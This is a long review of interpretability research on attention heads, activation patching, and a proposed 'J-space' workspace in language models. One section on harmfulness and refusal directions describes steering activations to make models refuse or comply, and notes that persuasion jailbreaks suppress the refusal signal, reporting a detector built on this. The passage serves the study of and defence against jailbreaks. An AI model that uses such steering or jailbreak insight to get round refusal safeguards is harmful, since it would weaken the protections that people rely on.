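Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Researchers had attributed this ability to two kinds of attention head. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the head helps predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. A function-vector head outputs a compact encoding of the task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can add this encoding to a prompt without examples to make the model perform the task.

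*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The induction score is the attention a head gives to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeats. For the function-vector score, Yin and Steinhardt gave the model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average on correctly labeled examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

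In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores were still related, because in most models the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. A correlation like this can't show whether only one mechanism produces the behavior while the other merely accompanies it.

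The pair then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Accuracy fell most when they ablated function-vector heads, less when they ablated induction heads, and least when they ablated random heads. As the share of ablated heads grew, the effects of ablating function-vector heads and induction heads converged, possibly because the two sets overlapped more.

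To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations of each type while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then did about as little harm as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The exclusion is incomplete, since a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile for induction is outside the top 2% and could still be ablated. But if such moderate induction behavior explained the drop in accuracy, ablating the strongest induction heads should have done more damage than it did.

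The order reversed when in-context learning was measured as in earlier work on induction heads, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed this measure more than ablating function-vector heads did. Together the two results form a double dissociation, but the second is weaker. The difference between the two ablations' effects shrank in larger models, and in the smallest models neither ablation had a larger effect than ablating random heads.

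So "in-context learning" was a jingle, one name for two abilities. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which made the original case for induction heads, had already reported that ablating most other heads seemed to improve the token-based measure. It attributes this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more for the context to contribute. The measure can therefore rise when the model gets worse at predicting text.

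The training history complicates the claim that the two kinds of head are separate. In seven Pythia models, a family with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

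They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall as they gain other functions. They think this alternative fits less well with the harm done by ablating function-vector heads that have low induction scores. Removing induction heads *during* training would be a more direct test. If function-vector heads need induction first, they should then develop late or not at all. In any case, a head's name describes it at one point in training, and two names that fit different heads at the end may have fitted the same head earlier.

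### Harmfulness and refusal

Adding a "refusal direction" to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness, because models mostly refuse harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

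They read the activations at two places, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. They chose these because removing the formatting tokens made models refuse much less often. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model later accepted resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by what the model did, so the same request resembled other accepted requests.

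The team computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the two might have looked like duplicates if the team had measured only refusals. The team therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

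Zhao and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a request about making a bomb, which the model would normally answer with "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The two directions push refusals the same way but have opposite effects on this question, which is hard to explain if they are one quantity at two strengths. The dose problem is also small here, because the directions have a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so steering with one at strength 10 applies the other at about 1.

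The experiment is better evidence that the two directions differ than that both are named correctly. A reader commenting on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model that answers "No" to a question hasn't refused, since refusing would mean declining to answer. The team replied that "refusal" was mainly a functional description, and that the direction mostly carries a signal to produce words such as "Sorry" or "No". A more accurate name might be "refusal-wording direction".

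The low cosine could also come partly from the difference in position, just as correlations between questionnaires depend partly on whether they use the same method. *HARC* (2026) extends the analysis to tokens in the model's response and reports similar structure in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

Two separate directions can still be part of the same causal chain. If harmfulness causes refusal by raising the refusal signal, then clamping the refusal direction while steering along the harmfulness direction should prevent the extra refusals but leave the "Certainly" answers. If refusals still rise, harmfulness also causes them in some other way.

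The distinction can help detect jailbreaks, because some of them lower the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place. In tests on Qwen2 with persuasion jailbreaks, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

### When an intervention creates its own effect

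The attention-head experiments removed components. Activation patching instead replaces part of a model's activation on one input with its value on another. If a model is completing "The Colosseum is in" and patching in part of its activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes it answer "Paris", the patched part seems to carry the location. Researchers can also patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction to patch by training that direction to produce the desired change in output.

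Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$. The first unit varies but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives these results:

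| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| First unit | $(5, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Second unit | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Third unit | $(1, 0, 5)$ | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second units | $(3, 2, 1)$ | 5 |

Patching along the direction that mixes the two units works perfectly, though patching either unit alone does nothing. The first unit differs between the inputs, and because the direction includes both units, the patch adds half of that difference to the second, giving it a value it never has on any real input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

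Makelov's team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it should name Mary. Earlier researchers had found that the model relies on a signal about which name came first, and that the MLP in one layer contributes little to it. The team patched that signal and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. Patching the whole MLP gave −8%, so the preference grew slightly. Patching a single direction learned by DAS gave 46.7%, but the effect fell to 13.5% when the team removed the part that the MLP's output weights ignore. These weights compress 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no influence on the output, which leaves plenty of room for such mixtures.

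In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Once they removed the part that the output ignores, patching raised the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so the check would reject a good direction.

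The same calculation keeps 40% of the effect for the supposedly illusory mix, so the wrong direction scores better on the check. If the researcher first rescales the remaining part to length 1, both directions keep the whole effect, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the third unit look worse, but it gives both directions the same score. Makelov's team also acknowledged that the roles in the small example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges them. The case for a real illusion therefore depends on GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

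The two teams disagree over what counts as an effect in GPT-2. The patch that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of a preference without changing any answer. Makelov's team anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three such contributions together would reliably change the answer. Both points are fair, but neither explains why patching one direction in the MLP should have a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP.

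Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer an explanation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Suppose that changing the input moves an activation by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and that the output changes by $w \cdot \Delta$ with $w = (1, 1)$. Patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching along a unit direction $d$ has an effect of $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$, which reaches its maximum of 1.207 when $d$ points halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. Patching along the orthogonal direction then has an effect of −0.207. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, patching everything has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still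 has an effect of 0.5, as in the illusion.

Training a method to produce the largest possible effect pushes it toward these halfway directions. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the whole-activation effect beside every learned one.

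This is a useful warning, but it doesn't settle whether any particular direction is faithful to the model's computation. In the GPT-2 experiment, a DAS direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, against 123.6% for the whole residual stream, and Makelov's team had good independent evidence that this direction was faithful. The main lesson for judging novelty is that a researcher should train the new and old directions in the same way before calling a difference in their effects a causal increment. If she learns the new one with DAS and takes the old one from a difference in means, the new one may steer more strongly only because she trained it to.

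### Maps powerful enough to fit anything

DAS patches along straight directions, but some concepts may have a more complicated form inside a model. A natural extension allows curved, non-linear maps between the model's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, one can align any algorithm with any network under five assumptions:

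- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

If an activation still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's output, and set the activation to a value that makes the network produce that output. The map is then doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

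In experiments, the team found such maps even for networks that didn't meet the last assumption. On the task with Mary and John, the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so how complex a map is needed may indicate something about what the network has learned.

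The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, and the team calls the construction a form of extreme overfitting. But their trained maps did score highly on held-out examples, so testing on new data from the same source isn't enough protection. Probes that memorize have the same problem, and here it appears in a causal method. A researcher who uses a flexible map should also run it on an untrained copy of the network. A high score there means the map can supply the structure even when the network has learned nothing.

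### Stating what the claim depends on

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support one causal explanation over its rivals. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), activation patching needs at least three. The components under study must account for all the relevant causal routes, the patch must not activate a dormant route, and the score must reflect the behavior of interest. The GPT-2 dispute concerns the last two. One assumption for ablation is that the researcher has removed everything the model represents about the concept.

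Lin and Liu argue that authors often treat a high score as if it established these conditions. They want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They borrow this practice from econometrics, where researchers expect such disclosure and argue over the assumptions.

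Their argument for disclosing identification assumptions is stronger than their evidence that papers rarely do so. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section would appear. In a smaller audit of the main text of ten hand-picked papers, one coder found no dedicated section, though six papers discussed their assumptions in part.

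Joshi and colleagues similarly ask researchers to say which explanations their experiments can't tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Two directions that match in every experiment so far may likewise differ in one that nobody has run, so it is safer to conclude only that they are the same under the interventions tested.

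For the error-awareness direction, a disclosed claim might read: "With output confidence held fixed at layer 15, steering along this direction raises abstention by 8 points." The researcher would be assuming that later layers don't turn the steering into a change in confidence, and could test this by clamping confidence in those layers too.

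## Is the J-space more than the logit lens shows?

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a small part of each activation has a special role. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) named this part the J-space and compared it to a global workspace, the shared mental store that one theory of consciousness places in the human brain. They found it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which they present as a refinement of the logit lens. If the logit lens shows the same thing, much of what they reported is an old measure with a new name.

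*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments by outsiders whom Anthropic invited to comment. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and divides the paper under review into four claims. He accepts the scientific claim that models keep intermediate results in some kind of "cognitive space", and the methodological claim that the logit lens and the J-lens both find this space but the J-lens does it better. He is partly persuaded of the pragmatic claim that the J-lens is useful in practice, for example in auditing. He takes no strong position on the philosophical claim that the space is analogous to a global workspace. Since Nanda thinks the logit lens also finds the cognitive space, a reader can agree with him that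 the space exists and still doubt that finding it required a new lens.

### How the J-lens differs from its relatives

The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier activations, works only if the middle layers store a concept along the same direction that the last layer uses for it. The J-lens drops that assumption. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it records how much each coordinate of the final activation changes when a researcher nudges each coordinate of an earlier one. These derivatives differ from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee's team averaged them over a thousand passages of 128 tokens:

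$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{s \ge t}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, $L$ is the last layer, and the angle brackets stand for the average over passages and positions. Because $s$ can equal $t$ or come after it, the average covers the effect on the current position and on every later one. The readout is then

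$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

and setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

Suppose a model stores "spider" along the second of two coordinates, and later layers move it to the first, which the output matrix $W_U$ uses to score "spider". The activation is $(0, 3)$ and the row of $W_U$ for "spider" is $(1, 0)$, so the logit lens gives a score of 0. The Jacobian of the move, $J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$, turns the activation into $(3, 0)$, so the J-lens gives a score of 3. The dot product of the original activation with $(0, 1)$, the row of $W_U J_\ell$ for "spider", gives the same score. Each token in the vocabulary has such a row, called its J-lens vector.

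The tuned lens also fits a matrix for each layer, plus a constant term, but trains them to match the model's final predictions. This makes it a regression, which picks up correlations, while the J-lens uses derivatives, which measure how changing an activation would change the output. Suppose a coordinate $x$ has no effect on the final score for "Paris", which comes entirely from a signal $z$ at another position. If $x$ and $z$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a regression gives $x$ a weight of 0.8, while the derivative is zero. A tuned lens can therefore show an answer that the model has yet to compute from this activation. Gurnee and colleagues saw this on a question whose unstated intermediate step was Mars and whose answer was "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

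There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so combining enough of them can produce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. This doesn't define a subspace. For example, if the vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and only one can be used at a time, the J-space is three rays from the origin. It contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but not their sum, $(1,1)$.

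An algorithm that can choose the best 25 vectors from a large set will reconstruct part of an activation even if the vectors are random. The team therefore subtracted the variance explained by vectors chosen from an equally large random set. After this subtraction, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

Murphy and Brostow (2026) have since given the name "J-space" another meaning. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, they use it for the geometry of the J-lens vectors, and note that Gurnee's team reserves it for the restricted set of sums.

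### Reading the steps a model does not write down

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts they had assembled, in which the model has to work out a concept that is in neither the prompt nor the expected next token. They counted the concept as recovered if it ranked among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer, and combined the results over many values of $k$.

The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantially on multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. The tuned lens did worse than both, and recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry. For those two sets, the team took readings at a period or a line break, where the next token gives no clue to the hidden concept.

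The order reverses when the goal is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The team considers this a virtue, since the J-lens isn't meant to anticipate the output. That is reasonable, but it means that which lens looks best depends on the benchmark. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The J-lens ranked the answer around 11,000th in the first layer and reached single digits only in the last. A poor rank for the answer is compatible with the original findings, although the post also reports that the J-lens lost on a task that it should win according to its own theory.

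The readouts of the J-lens and the logit lens differ about as much as they ever do between about 38% and 58% of the network's depth. Their top words rarely match there, even though the average cosine between a word's J-lens vector and its logit-lens vector rises from near zero to around 0.7. At a cosine of 0.7, the two vectors share only about half of their squared length, which leaves enough difference to reorder a vocabulary of many thousands of words. From about 62% onward, the logit lens begins to show useful intermediate steps, and its readouts move steadily toward those of the J-lens. All three lenses agree in the last few layers.

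Correcting for changes of direction between layers may account for only part of the J-lens's advantage. Nanda points out that versions restricted to the current token only mildly outperform the logit lens in tests by Gurnee's team, and attributes the rest of the gap to counting effects on later tokens. For example, after "Michael Jordan" a model may already have retrieved "basketball", but a lens aimed only at the next word will tend to miss it because "basketball" is unlikely to come next. Gurnee's team, however, describes the variants it tested as fairly consistent with one another, and told Nanda that even the single-token version looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Reading later tokens was not new either, since Gurnee's team cites an earlier method with the same target, the "future lens".

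Results on other models are mixed. Nanda and two junior colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 passages. They reproduced its advantage over the logit lens on multilingual prompts and typos, and Nanda also counts associations as a success despite low scores. They did not reproduce it on poetry or arithmetic, which he thinks could reflect mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model. *The Jacobian lens* reports results for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, where the J-lens scored 0.039 on poetry against 0.031 for the logit lens, and 0.053 against 0.003 on associations. All four scores are low, since a perfect score would be 1. So small a model may lack the hidden steps, or may store them in some other form.

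Several successors to the J-lens try to improve its early-layer readouts, which are mostly noise. The R-lens, introduced in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changes only how the derivatives are calculated. It treats certain factors in the normalization and MLP steps as constants and halves the gradient through one product, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which accompanies a set of downloadable lenses. The model's activations stay the same, so any difference in the readouts comes from the lens. The R-lens's developers report clearer readouts in early layers, including some concepts that the J-lens missed.

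Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, go further with the J++ lens. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. They also adopt the R-lens's derivatives and filter out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, and they report that it reveals hidden steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. This is plausible, but a fair comparison with the logit lens would also filter spurious words out of the logit lens's readouts.

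The J-lens deserves its own name as a new instrument, at least for large models. It needs no labels, takes one matrix multiplication per layer to use, and beat both older lenses on hidden steps with as few as ten passages. Its successors are also a reason for caution about any boundary drawn with it. Gurnee and colleagues place the start of the workspace at about 38% of the depth, partly because J-lens readouts are empty before that. They say they don't know whether this is a fact about the model or a failure of the lens, and a lens that reads earlier layers better could move the boundary.

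### What quantity does the lens measure?

The logit lens measures how ready the model is to produce a word. The J-lens seems to measure the same thing over a longer stretch of text, which would make it a better instrument but not a measure of something new. A second instrument that Gurnee's team built supports this reading.

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for "photosynthesis", which the model splits into several tokens. The team therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would appear, then averaged the model's activations at that point. They subtracted the average over all the words and multiplied the result by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This is linear discriminant analysis, a classification method from the 1930s. On single-token words, the template lens did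 slightly worse than the J-lens on one test and slightly better on another. Only the J-lens deteriorated sharply on multi-token words.

A mathematical result called Stein's lemma helps explain why two such different procedures agree. If an input $x$ is normally distributed, the average slope of a function $g$ equals the covariance of $g$ with $x$ divided by the variance of $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big]$$

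For example, if one coordinate has a variance of 4 and its covariance with the chance of saying "spider" is 0.4, the average slope is 0.1. The left side is roughly what the J-lens computes, and the right side is the template. So if activations were normally distributed and the chance of saying a word depended on nothing else, the J-lens vector would be almost the same as a standard classifier for "the model is about to say this word". Neither condition holds exactly, and Gurnee and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation. The template lens also skips to the answer to some extent, as the tuned lens does, so it isn't interchangeable with the J-lens.

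Murphy and Brostow compared the J-lens directly with the logit lens, a comparison that Gurnee's team didn't focus on. They tested whether different language models arrange words in the same way, scoring each pair of models from 0 (unrelated arrangements) to 1 (the same arrangement up to scale). Across 207 pairs from different model families, J-lens vectors from late layers scored 0.78. With $J$ set to the identity, which leaves only the output matrix, the score was 0.64. Most of the agreement was therefore already present in the vectors that the logit lens uses, and the Jacobian added 0.14. In the first layer, the J-lens vectors scored only 0.50, below the logit-lens baseline.

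Gurnee and colleagues also define a distance that could compare the J-space directly with its logit-lens counterpart, the set of sparse sums of rows of $W_U$. Let $d_F(x)$ be how far an activation $x$ lies from the nearest point in a set $F$. The distance between two sets is

$$\Delta(F, G) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(d_F(x) - d_G(x))^2\big]}.$$

They propose it for comparing versions of the J-space, such as one with a larger vocabulary. A small value wouldn't show that the two sets are the same, though a large one would show that they differ. For example, suppose every activation lies along the diagonal, such as $(3, 3)$. A ray along the first axis and a ray along the second each leave an error of 3, so the distance between them is zero even though they capture entirely different parts of the activation.

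A nested comparison would be more informative. A researcher could predict what a model will report, or which intermediate step it used, from logit-lens readings at every layer, then add the J-lens readings and see whether the predictions improve. Results from the middle layers suggest that they would. Until someone measures by how much, it is safest to describe the J-lens as measuring a familiar quantity, the model's readiness to output a word, where the logit lens fails.

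### A small part of the vector with most of the effect

Gurnee and colleagues make a stronger case that this readiness has an effect researchers hadn't expected. In one example, a model had chosen soccer as its sport and was about to name it. When they swapped the J-lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the model named rugby instead. But a swap like this can't show that the J-space is special, because a direction outside it might work equally well.

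They therefore built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about rugby", for instance, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into its J-space part, a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and everything else. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. After scaling all the changes to the same size, they repeated the swaps and counted how often the new concept reached the model's top five words:

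| What the team swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Everything else in the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the remaining 5% fell to zero.

Some of this large difference follows from how the test works. J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that most raise a word's probability, so removing them from a concept vector leaves a remainder that does little to raise that probability. The test also scales the two parts to equal length. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, while the rest is nearly full length. Making them equal strengthens the J-space part by a factor of 3.8 relative to the rest. The experiment therefore measures the effect per unit of length, not how much each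 part contributes in an ordinary run of the model.

The clamp is less informative here than it looks because the team applied it at every position and layer. In the last layers, the J-lens vector for "rugby" is nearly the same as the row of $W_U$ that produces the word's score, so holding that coordinate fixed also holds the score nearly fixed. The effect would therefore disappear whatever route it had taken through the earlier layers.

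A second experiment largely avoids these problems because the concept the team swapped wasn't the word the model had to say. For example, in a question about the capital of an unnamed country, the model has to identify the country first. The team estimated a vector for each such intermediate concept from prompts that implied it in different ways, then split the vector as before. The J-space part held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping this part changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of 90 questions, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the rest worked in 28%, and in only 6% when the team also clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates.

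The 28% makes the J-space look less exclusive than the 5% in the first experiment did. But the fall to 6% is good evidence that much of the remaining effect passes through the J-space, because the clamp fixed the intermediate concept and left the answer free to change. (The clamp covered 25 or so words per concept, and if "Beijing" was among those for China, it would have held back some answers too.)

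In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the vector for China simply contains some "Beijing". In Qwen, however, Nanda found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that his questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. The best evidence that hidden steps in the J-space causally affect the answer therefore still comes mainly from Claude models.

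### Which properties has anyone tested with the logit lens?

All of this compares the J-space with the rest of the activation, which is a different question from whether it beats the logit lens. A logit-lens vector might also have most of the effect and little of the variance. The original experiments used many different controls:

| Property | What the team compared J-lens vectors with |
|---|---|
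| Showing hidden steps | Logit lens and tuned lens |
| Changing the output when ablated | Logit lens and tuned lens |
| Redirecting an answer when swapped | Logit lens and tuned lens |
| Controlling what the model reports | The rest of the concept vector |
| Responding to "think about X" | A probe with its J-space part removed |
| Holding a limited number of concepts | Random directions |
| Supporting reasoning more than routine prediction | Random directions |
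| Reaching many later components | Random directions, neuron weights, sparse autoencoder features and rotated J-lens vectors |

The J-lens did clearly better on ablation and swapping. Removing an intermediate concept's J-lens direction on two-step questions changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, and swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer more often in all three Claude models tested. But ablation removes however much of the activation lies along a direction, and that amount can differ between lenses. The team measured the effect by KL divergence, which for small changes grows with roughly the square of the amount removed, so removing 1.4 times as much would be enough to double it. That would still make the J-lens vector a better match for what the model stored, but it wouldn't mean the vector had a different function.

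The lower rows of the table list the properties that make the J-space sound like a workspace, but give no logit-lens results for them. One of these properties is broadcast. The team found that the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, while it hardly amplified the output directions of single neurons. If a logit-lens vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the corresponding J-lens vector, and the MLP treats the rest of it like a random direction, then the vector has two parts. If these are still at right angles after amplification, the MLP amplifies the whole vector $\sqrt{(0.7\times 10)^2 + 0.71^2}$, or about 7, times as much as a random direction. An experimenter who had tested only logit-lens vectors might therefore have reported the same discovery.

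An earlier team had already made part of this discovery with the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues credit that team with finding the unspoken entity in a two-step question and then patching along the corresponding direction to redirect the answer. They also say the logit lens captures much of the same workspace-like structure, though less reliably.

The evidence about when a model uses this information seems new. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, and the team swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" was about equally common in the readouts for all four tasks, so the J-lens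 alone couldn't have shown which tasks depended on the "Spanish" vector.

A similar experiment involved the length of a line of text, which models track to break lines in the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, numbers were almost absent from the J-lens readouts, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the team asked for the length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

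These results show much more than that some directions raise the probability of some words. The model evidently has the same information in more than one form, and uses the form that the J-lens can detect when it has to report the information or do something unusual with it. The samples are small, with eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the other, but the effects are large. The results support a new causal role for word-related directions. Repeating both experiments with logit-lens vectors could show whether the J-lens was necessary to find that role.

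### From privileged directions to a global workspace

In global workspace theory, many specialized processes work unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store with limited room that they can all read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain-based version of the theory, call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They consider it uncontroversial that the theory helps explain how language models work. The theory suggested experiments that an engineer might not have thought of. That counts in favor of the name on Cronbach and Meehl's view that a construct should lead to new predictions.

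They also list differences between the J-space and a human workspace. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, and a transformer has no loops to keep a thought active within a single pass. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, while people can usually hold three or four items in mind, but this count overstates the J-space's capacity because many of the vectors stand for aspects of one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were in the J-space at once, and only one or two at any single layer.

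Another mark of the human workspace is ignition, a sudden all-or-nothing commitment to one interpretation. After Dehaene and colleagues asked for a test, Gurnee's team fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the depth they settled on one country or the other. This is useful evidence that something changes at that depth, because the team could measure it without the J-lens. But the rest of the activation also switched, somewhat later and less sharply, so ignition does little to distinguish the J-space from it.

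Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims of increasing strength. A "privileged set" consists of representations the model can report and reason with. A "privileged stream" also requires common machinery that ties these representations together, so that what is already in the stream affects what can enter it. A workspace in the theory's full sense connects specialized modules and broadcasts to all of them. Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the privileged set but only suggestive support for the stream, and note that Gurnee and colleagues provide no evidence of separate modules.

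They also see a selection effect in the evidence for broadcast. The J-lens picks out directions with large effects on later output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model as well, even if they share no mechanism. If one direction matters because it helps with arithmetic and another because it helps with fiction, both will appear in the J-space.

The computational neuroscientist Aran Nayebi raises a more general objection, that any trained autoregressive model, meaning one that learns to predict each token from those before it, would show such alignment. There is good reason to expect this, since training rewards whatever helps produce the right words, and each layer adds to a running total that feeds into the output matrix. Nanda similarly argues that many parts of the network have to use the same direction for each concept, and that the direction that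 produces the matching word is a natural choice because training keeps reinforcing it.

Murphy and Brostow's results suggest an even stronger objection. They computed J-lens vectors for 19 image classifiers never trained on text, using the 1,000 image categories in place of words. After they fitted a single rotation on some of the category names, vectors from a language model could steer an image classifier toward categories left out of the fit, and the reverse also worked. Output-related directions with a shared geometry therefore don't require autoregressive training, and finding them is weak evidence of anything like a mind's workspace.

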